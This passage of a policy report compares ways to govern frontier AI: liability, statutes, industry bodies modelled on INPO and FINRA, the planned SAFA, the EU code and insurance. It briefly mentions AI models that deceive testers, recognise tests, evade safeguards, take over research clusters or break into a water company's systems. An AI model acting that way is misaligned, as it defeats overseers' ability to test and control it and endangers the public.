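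Courts can also require more than an industry's usual practice. In 1932 a federal appeals court held the owner of two tugboats responsible for barges lost in a storm, because the tugs had no working radios to receive weather warnings. Few tugs carried radios at the time, but the court held that a whole industry can fall short of reasonable care. By the same reasoning, a developer might lose a negligence case even if it had kept every promise in the Accord. A developer that ignored a precaution all its rivals had adopted would have an even weaker defense, so voluntary standards can gain some legal force.

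The Federal Trade Commission can act against unfair or deceptive business practices and can order companies to supply information before it accuses them of anything. In September 2025 it opened an inquiry into companion chatbots and ordered seven companies, including OpenAI, Meta and xAI, to explain how they tested the effects on children. METR accepted a company's redactions, but an agency with this power does not have to. However, an inquiry only collects evidence, and the FTC would still have to show that a practice broke the law.

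General law works best when a victim can trace a specific loss to one company. It is slow, usually begins after the harm, and deters poorly when a disaster would cost more than the company could pay. Amodei's view that liability should accompany regulation without replacing it is therefore sound. A release rule can prevent some harm, and the threat of a lawsuit gives developers a reason to take precautions that no regulator thought to require.

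### Which gaps a statute closes

Mandatory rules do better on some of the five tests used to compare promises and laws than on others, because a statute can apply widely and still leave the main decision to the developer.

| Test | What the laws in force improve | What they leave open |
|---|---|---|
| Whom does it cover? | Large developers cannot opt out | Penalties for new companies with little revenue, and developers abroad |
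| Who checks? | Illinois auditors and the European Commission have legal rights of access | American developers choose their own auditors, where they need one at all |
| What does a breach cost? | Fines replace embarrassment as the only certain cost | State fines are tiny for the biggest companies |
| Who decides? | The EU can have a model restricted or withdrawn | The company decides on the initial release everywhere |
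| Can those under the limit appeal? | Courts can review fines and orders | A start-up may run out of money before a court rules |

The clearest gain from mandatory rules is coverage, because a law can impose the same delay on both companies in the free-rider example without the antitrust risk of a private pact. But this works only if the law itself requires the delay. S.B. 53 requires both companies to publish a policy but lets each write its own, so it makes racing more visible without making it much less profitable.

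Statutes can close most of the remaining gaps in the table, but larger fines require better evidence and fairer appeals, and a public veto over releases requires testers who can finish on time. Legislators could also let a regulator choose the auditor from an approved list and charge the developer for the work, so that the company could not dismiss an auditor who reports problems.

Legislation is also slow. New York's legislature passed the RAISE Act in June 2025, and the law's first duties will begin about 18 months later. A September 2026 letter on the website of the New York State Assembly (2026) called on all frontier laboratories to immediately negotiate an independently verifiable pacing agreement, because AI was likely to advance faster than governments could act. The letter said such an agreement would not replace state, federal or international action.

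A law cannot settle scientific questions that evaluators have not settled, such as how to test a model that recognises tests. It can, however, change who bears the risk of that uncertainty. Under current laws, a developer may release a model unless someone can show that the developer has broken a rule. Under an aviation-style law, the developer would first have to produce enough evidence that the model is safe. If the tests were too poor to provide that evidence, the developer would have to delay the release.

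## Can an industry body do the work if the law stands behind it?

Legislators can set a safety duty in law and leave the detailed tests and some of the enforcement to a self-regulatory organisation, which an industry runs or pays for. American nuclear operators, chemical companies and stockbrokers have all used such organisations, with very different degrees of legal backing.

### Nuclear operators

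In March 1979 a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted down. By the end of that year, the companies that ran American nuclear plants had founded the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO). They understood that another accident at any plant could turn the public against all of them. The political scientist Joseph Rees titled his 1994 history of INPO *Hostages of Each Other*.

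About every two years, INPO sends a team to each plant for roughly two weeks, including some people who work at other companies' plants. The team watches the operators, inspects equipment, reads maintenance records and interviews staff, and INPO then rates the plant from 1 (best) to 5. INPO does not publish the ratings, but chief executives learn at its annual meeting how their plants compare with others. Rees thought that embarrassment in front of their peers strongly motivated them.

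INPO can't fine a company or close a plant, but the federal regulator, the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), can do both. INPO criticised the management of Peach Bottom, another Pennsylvania plant, for years without much effect. In 1987 the NRC shut the plant down after learning that operators had been sleeping in the control room. INPO then sent the owner a scathing assessment, and the company's two top executives soon left. Peer pressure worked on most companies, but this one took INPO seriously only after the NRC had stepped in.

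Insurance also gives operators a reason to stay in INPO and earn good ratings. The plants' owners have a mutual insurer, Nuclear Electric Insurance Limited, which requires INPO membership and charges well-rated plants less. Federal rules require operators to carry about $1 billion of cover for cleaning up a damaged reactor, so a company that left INPO would have trouble keeping its licence.

The Price-Anderson Act of 1957 gives the companies an even stronger reason to want each other's plants inspected. If an accident costs more than the plant's own liability insurance covers, every operator in the country must contribute, up to about $158 million per reactor. A company with ten reactors could owe about $1.58 billion for an accident at another company's plant.

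Emergency automatic shutdowns fell from about seven per reactor in 1980 to about one in 1990. INPO probably contributed to the drop, but the NRC tightened its own rules in the same years, so nobody can say how much.

### Chemical companies

The chemical industry had its own disaster in 1984, when gas from a pesticide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. In 1989 the main American trade association, the Chemical Manufacturers Association, adopted Responsible Care, a programme that required members to accept principles and codes of practice on matters such as pollution and plant safety. In the early years the association did not require outside inspections or expel any member for breaking the codes.

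Andrew King and Michael Lenox tested the programme in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), using data from 1987 to 1996 on 3,606 factories belonging to about 1,500 companies. They weighted each factory's reported toxic emissions by how poisonous each chemical was, then compared the total with what they would expect from a factory of that size in that line of business. This let them compare members with non-members without penalising a company for being large.

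Companies that joined tended to be dirtier than others in the same business. After joining, they improved no faster than non-members, and some evidence suggested they improved more slowly. King and Lenox concluded that self-regulation is hard to sustain without explicit sanctions. A poor performer could benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

The researchers could not assign companies to the programme at random, so members may have differed from non-members in ways they didn't measure. Shanti Gamper-Rabindran and Stephen Finger later tried to correct for this and reached a similar result, finding that members' plants emitted about 16% more pollution than comparable plants. But they also found that the programme reduced accidents at members' plants by about 69%.

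These findings are consistent if members acted in their own interest. An explosion wrecks the company's own plant, while pollution mostly harms the neighbours. Accidents therefore resemble the version of the earlier two-developer example in which a reckless company hurts itself, and pollution resembles the free-rider version. An AI industry body without enforcement powers might similarly persuade developers to stop agents from taking over their own research clusters, but do much less to prevent attacks on other people's systems.

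The association later made outside certification compulsory, which suggests that it too saw the weakness of unchecked promises.

### Stockbrokers

The Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA) is a private non-profit body that supervises more than 3,000 American brokerage firms. Federal law requires nearly every firm that trades securities with the public to join, and members' fees fund the organization. FINRA writes rules, examines firms and licenses individual brokers.

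If FINRA's staff believe a firm has broken the rules, they file a complaint. A hearing panel, normally one FINRA hearing officer and two people from the industry, can fine, suspend or expel the firm. Because the law requires membership, expulsion usually ends the firm's business with the public. In 2021 FINRA fined the trading app Robinhood $57 million and ordered it to pay customers about $13 million, partly because of misleading information and service failures.

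A firm that loses can appeal inside FINRA, then to the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), and finally to a federal court. The SEC also approves FINRA's rules, inspects its work and can bring its own cases. The Council on Foreign Relations' *The U.S. Is About to Design an AI Regulator* notes that public representatives must outnumber industry representatives on FINRA's board. Still, critics worry that the public members may develop conflicts of interest of their own and gradually lose sight of the public's priorities.

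The SEC has also needed its powers over the self-regulator. In 1996 it censured FINRA's predecessor, the National Association of Securities Dealers, for failing to police dealers who were keeping trading costs high. The association agreed to spend $100 million more on enforcement over five years. Without the SEC, customers would have had to rely on the dealers' own association to admit that it had been too lenient.

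The courts also insist on public supervision. In 2024 a federal appeals court held that FINRA probably could not expel a firm before the SEC could review the decision, because a private body may not use that power alone. Congress would have to consider this limit if it gave an AI body the power to shut companies out of the market. Kevin Frazier, a legal scholar at the University of Texas, examines the problem in a paper whose abstract appears in Legal Theory Blog's *Frazier on Whether a FINRA for AI Survives Constitutional Scrutiny* (2026). He considers existing government systems unsuited to detecting the risks of highly capable models or judging the laboratories' safeguards, which explains why a private body is attractive despite the legal difficulty.

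Steele (2026) draws a more cautious lesson from finance in *Financial Crises Teach Us*, arguing that self-regulatory organisations can play a narrow role in governing AI but cannot replace public oversight.

### How frontier AI compares

Where INPO and FINRA succeed, they do so under conditions that Responsible Care lacked. Leaving the body does a company serious harm, and a public regulator can act when the body fails or a member defies it. It also helps if inspectors can measure what they are looking for, and if one member's failure hurts the others.

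An AI developer can currently leave a safety body without serious consequences. It does not need to be a member to buy chips, train a model or sell one, and no law requires it to carry insurance against a catastrophe.

The public regulator is weak as well. The Associated Press's *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety* (2026) reports that CAISI gets $10 million a year. That is about an eighth of its British counterpart's budget and roughly a ninetieth of what the NRC spends. In November CAISI had no permanent head and had stopped publishing its research. Two former government officials said that CAISI officials had also recently been asked to report informally to a White House office. Some people think this could bring CAISI more prominence and money, but critics fear that politics will influence its findings. An AI company that defied an industry body would have much less to fear from CAISI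 than Peach Bottom's owner had from the NRC.

Measurement is also harder for AI. An examiner can count the money missing from a customer's account, and INPO can count emergency shutdowns, but AI evaluators still lack measures that reliable. The Council on Foreign Relations adds that models soon score near the top of a test, nobody reports the uncertainty in the results, and a certificate can go out of date when the developer changes the system.

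AI developers share a reputation to some extent. The July break-in at Hugging Face increased public alarm about the whole industry, and the leading companies are few enough to watch one another. But in INPO's early years, most nuclear operators sold electricity in separate territories at prices that state regulators approved, so an operator lost no customers by telling another about a faulty valve. If OpenAI has to withdraw a model, Anthropic and Google can win its business, so AI developers have more reason than nuclear operators did to hide their own weaknesses and less reason to help a rival fix one.

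Frontier AI therefore only partly meets the conditions. Congress could fairly quickly change what a company loses by leaving the industry body and how strong the regulator is, but better measurement depends on research.

### Hassabis's plan for a standards body

Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind published the best-known plan for an AI version of FINRA, *A Framework for Frontier AI and the Dawning of a New Age*, on July 14, 2026. It proposes an American standards body overseen by the federal government and funded mostly by industry. Axios' *Google DeepMind's Demis Hassabis calls for U.S.-led global AI watchdog* (2026) reports that he wants independent experts to hold a majority on the board, alongside representatives of industry, government and open-source developers.

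The body would work in stages:

1. It chooses a set of benchmarks and a threshold. A model that reaches the threshold is "frontier-class", and its developer becomes a frontier laboratory.
2. The laboratory voluntarily gives the body its model up to 30 days before release. The body tests for cyber and biological dangers, and for signs that the model deceives people or gets around its safeguards.
3. Once the tests prove reliable, a frontier model must pass them before anyone can deploy it in the United States.
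4. If the danger grows, the body could coordinate a slowdown among the laboratories.

Companies would help design the tests at first, but later the body would write its own and keep them secret. Hassabis suggests updating the tests perhaps every three months. The rules could apply to open and closed models from any country, but would exempt start-ups and universities whose models fall below the threshold.

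The gradual start would let evaluators find out which tests work before a wrong result could ruin a company, and it would give legislators some evidence for deciding whether to make a pass compulsory. But during the voluntary stage, the plan does little more than the government's existing testing agreements. A company could withhold its riskiest model or ignore the result. Hassabis hopes that the prestige of being a frontier laboratory will draw companies in, and it may well attract those that want to be tested. A company that wants to avoid a test could train its model to score just below the threshold.

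Somebody also has to decide when the tests are good enough to become compulsory. If the companies have a large say, they can keep finding flaws in the tests and keep them voluntary indefinitely. A law could set a date after which companies must pass the tests, unless the supervising agency explains publicly why the tests are not ready.

The proposal won support from people who rarely agree. Fortune (2026) lists Microsoft's Satya Nadella and Mustafa Suleyman and Block's Jack Dorsey among its backers. Elon Musk called it "a good starting point", according to The Next Web's *AI’s fiercest rivals just agreed on one thing*. But they may have been supporting different things. The voluntary stage requires little of anyone, so a company can praise the whole plan while hoping the compulsory stage never comes.

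Other chief executives proposed different authorities. Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026) contrasts Hassabis's plan with Amodei's, in which a federal agency could block releases from the start, and with Altman's proposal for an international forum led by the United States. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) would also rely on government. Federal examiners would inspect each covered developer and judge whether its safety framework was adequate and whether the company followed it. Private verifiers could help later, but only the government could impose binding penalties. This design avoids the constitutional problem with private power, but it needs a large, expert public staff, which CAISI lacks.

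The Council on Foreign Relations article, by three current or former policy specialists in AI and security, accepts the basic form of Hassabis's plan but would let industry pay only for shared testing equipment. Neutral, non-industry money would pay for deciding what counts as "safe". This seems wise, because a company gains far more from an easy standard than from cheap testing equipment. The article also warns that a body with early access to every leading laboratory's models would be an exceptionally attractive target for spies, a problem FINRA has never had.

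### The Standards Authority for Frontier AI

In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). That effort stalled, and the White House told Google, OpenAI and Anthropic to reach an industry consensus before the government got involved. This let companies that opposed any new regulator stop one just by continuing to disagree.

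The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape* reported in late September that the three companies were going ahead on their own with plans for a body without government oversight, tentatively called the Standards Authority for Frontier AI (SAFA). They hoped to launch it by the end of 2026 or early in 2027.

SAFA would support outside organisations that test models before release, write guidelines for reporting incidents and set qualifications for auditors. According to Asianet Newsable's *GOOGL, OpenAI, Anthropic Are Reportedly Building Their Own AI Safety Watchdog*, it would also define how companies should carry out their existing voluntary commitments. The working group had not decided whether SAFA should test models itself. Some members wanted it to because they doubted CAISI had the resources to test models thoroughly.

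In the last reliable reports, from late September, SAFA was still a plan. It had no announced leader, and the companies had not decided who could join. 李 reports in the Chinese-language *报道：谷歌、OpenAI和Anthropic推进成立AI安全组织，最早今年年底启动* that the companies did not expect the first round of assessments to include Meta or many open-model developers, though SAFA's standards might cover them later if their models became capable enough.

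| What FINRA has | SAFA, as planned in September 2026 |
|---|---|
| A law that makes firms join | Nothing that obliges anyone to join |
| Power to fine, suspend and expel | Powers not set out |
| A public agency that approves its rules and inspects it | No government oversight |
| Appeals to that agency and then to a court | No appeal announced |
| More public than industry representatives on its board | Make-up of the board not announced |

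SAFA is modelled on FINRA but lacks the law that makes FINRA effective. The Accord requires six companies to hire auditors by the end of December, but Stan points out that there is no deadline for the auditors to finish their work. SAFA could still help by setting a shared definition of a qualified auditor and a proper audit. *Frontier AI Auditing* suggests four levels of assurance, ranging from a time-limited audit to continuous checks that would remain reliable even if someone tried to deceive the auditor. SAFA could require companies to state which level their auditor had reached. Customers would then know how thorough the audit was, though a thorough audit can still find that a company is dangerous.

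The companies would probably hire their first auditors before SAFA existed. If SAFA then set strict qualifications, a founding company might have to replace the auditor it had just chosen. The founders will therefore be somewhat tempted to write qualifications that their current auditors already meet.

### The European code: optional path, compulsory duties

The European Union separates the voluntary part from the compulsory part more clearly. Its AI Act imposes duties on developers of general-purpose models, and a voluntary code of practice, published in July 2025, describes one way to fulfil them. Independent experts drafted the code after consulting companies, researchers and campaigners. It has chapters on transparency, copyright and, for the most capable models, safety and security.

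The Act imposes the same duties on a company whether or not it signs the code. A company that signs can use the code to show the European Commission how it complies, while one that declines has to show that some other method meets those duties. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed. xAI signed only the safety and security chapter, and Meta refused, saying that the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

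This arrangement handles non-members better than SAFA would. A developer with a cheaper or cleverer safety method can use it, so the companies that helped shape the code cannot force their own method on everyone else. But developers that refuse to sign still have the same duty, and the Commission can fine them as it can fine signatories. Because the main penalty is a fine, enforcement does not depend on expelling companies that break the code.

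A company can still seek leniency by proposing an alternative that sounds equivalent but demands less. The Commission then needs enough experts to spot the difference. It gained the power to fine developers of these models only in August 2026, so there has been little time to see how it handles a disagreement.

### Licensed private governance

Dean Ball, who writes the newsletter Hyperdimensional and later worked on AI policy in the White House, proposed a different arrangement in *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025). The government would license several private bodies to set standards and certify developers. Developers could choose whether to join one, and the law would protect those that stayed certified from certain lawsuits over what customers did with their models.

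Under Ball's plan, if a criminal used a certified model to design a computer virus and a hospital sued the developer, the developer could invoke its certificate as a defence. An uncertified developer would not have that defence. The private body that issued the certificate could withdraw it if the developer broke the body's rules, and the government could withdraw the body's licence if it tolerated bad conduct.

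The plan gives companies a positive reason to join, which SAFA mostly lacks. It also lets several bodies try different methods. A specialised private body can hire faster and update its standards more easily than a legislature. Ball hoped to get technical competence without giving one agency power over the whole industry.

Competition between the bodies is dangerous because developers are their customers and may choose the most lenient one. Suppose a developer faces a 2% chance of a $5 billion judgment, for an expected cost of $100 million. A strict body's tests and delays would cost it $80 million, and a lenient body's $20 million. Both offer the same protection from the judgment, so the developer gains $20 million by joining the strict body and $80 million by joining the lenient one.

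The threat of losing the licence can reduce that advantage. If there is a chance r that the government shuts down the lenient body and its members lose their protection before they need it, joining that body is worth 100(1 − r) − 20, in millions of dollars. This falls to 20, the value of joining the strict body, only when r reaches 60%, and few regulators catch lax organisations that reliably. A better remedy is a legal minimum standard that every licensed body must apply, so that they compete on cost and skill above that level.

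The legal protection takes away some of victims' right to sue in return for supervision by a body that the developer picked. It also removes one reason for developers to take precautions the body overlooked. Amodei's opposition to a general liability shield suggests that at least one leading company does not consider this trade necessary. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark had earlier proposed a version in which developers must buy supervision from a licensed private regulator, so they need no reward for joining but cannot opt out.

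### Regulation by insurers

Insurers have long done some of the work of safety regulators. The Hartford Steam Boiler company, founded in 1866, sent engineers to inspect the boilers it insured, because it would have to pay if one exploded. An insurer loses money if it misjudges a bad company as a good one, whereas an auditor can still collect its fee. Insurers can also raise premiums by degrees, while a safety test usually ends in a pass or a fail.

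Insurers are better suited to frequent, modest harms, such as data leaks or agents that make unauthorised purchases, than to catastrophes. They can also leave the market. In late 2025 several American insurers asked regulators for permission to exclude AI claims from ordinary business policies. A company with $30 billion in yearly revenue may also pay for its own accidents and avoid the inspections.

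A law could require frontier developers to insure one another, as nuclear operators do. Suppose each of six developers carries $1 billion of its own insurance and must pay up to $2 billion more after an accident at any of them. If one developer's model causes $9 billion of damage, the six share the $8 billion that its policy doesn't cover, and each pays about $1.3 billion. Because each developer could owe money for another's accident, each would have good reason to question the others closely about safety beforehand, and the insurer could send inspectors on their behalf.

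The pool in this example could pay at most $13 billion. It would cover less than 3% of the losses from a $500 billion disaster, so premiums would be far too low for the danger. Compulsory mutual insurance would make developers care about one another's ordinary failures, but the government would still need a separate rule for the worst ones.

### Who pays, who punishes and who can shop around

| Design | Who pays | Who can expel or fine | What a non-member faces | How a company might seek leniency |
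|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hassabis's body | Mostly industry | Penalties not specified; later, failure would keep a model off the US market | Nothing at first, then the same test | Keep scores below the threshold or lobby for easier tests |
| SAFA | Not announced, presumably its members | Not set out | Possibly suspicion from customers | Leave, or choose the gentlest qualified auditor |
| EU code | Developers pay to comply; public money pays most of the enforcement costs | The Commission can fine; no club expels | The same legal duties | Sign only some chapters or propose a weaker alternative |
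| Licensed private governance | Developers, presumably through fees | The private body can withdraw a certificate; government can withdraw the body's licence | Ordinary lawsuits | Choose the most lenient body |
| Insurers | Developers, through premiums | The insurer can raise the price or cancel cover | Nothing, unless the law requires insurance | Choose the insurer that asks the fewest questions |

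A single body, as Hassabis proposes, prevents companies from playing one supervisor off against another. But a company that it treats unfairly cannot switch to another supervisor, so appeals matter more than under Ball's plan.

### One failed test, two outcomes

Suppose an industry body requires its members to show that a new model cannot break into a water company's control systems without human help. One member's model breaks in on four of ten attempts, so it fails the test, but the member sells access to the model anyway.

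In one version, the industry body is purely private, as SAFA is planned to be, but its membership contract allows fines. In the other, a statute requires membership and a passing test result, and a public agency supervises the body as the SEC supervises FINRA.

| Step | Purely private body | Supervised body |
|---|---|---|
| The model fails | The tester tells the member and the body, and neither the tester nor the body can block the launch | The tester tells the body and the agency, which can ask a court to stop the launch |
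| The member releases it | The body can demand withdrawal and, if its rules allow, warn the public | The body can order withdrawal, and the agency can seek an emergency court order |
| The body imposes a fine | The body can sue under the contract if the member won't pay | The body can suspend the member, and the agency can help to enforce the penalty |
| The member disputes the result | The member can use whatever appeal the contract offers | The member can appeal to the agency and then to a court |
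| The member resigns | The body loses its power over future releases | The member may no longer sell frontier models, so the agency can take it to court |
| The body does nothing | Other members can complain or leave | The agency can overrule the body or bring its own case |

The private body has its best chance of enforcing its rule if each member deposits a large sum in advance, because it would not have to sue for the money. But a fund that rivals use to punish one another for releasing products would invite an antitrust lawsuit, and a member could still leave once it had lost its deposit. A state attorney general could sue if the member had advertised that its models passed the body's tests, and the Commerce Department could try to use its export powers again, but neither would be enforcing the body's rule.

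A supervised industry body can still fail. Its directors may want to spare an important member, and the agency may lack the staff or political support to correct them. Appeals take time, so someone must decide whether the model stays on sale in the meantime. A sensible rule would suspend the service at once and give the member a hearing within days, because a wrongful suspension can be reversed, while damage to a water company's systems may take much longer to repair.

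If the member had published the model's weights, the supervised body could still fine it and block its later releases, but an order to withdraw the model would come too late. Enforcing the test on an open-weight model is therefore useful only before release.
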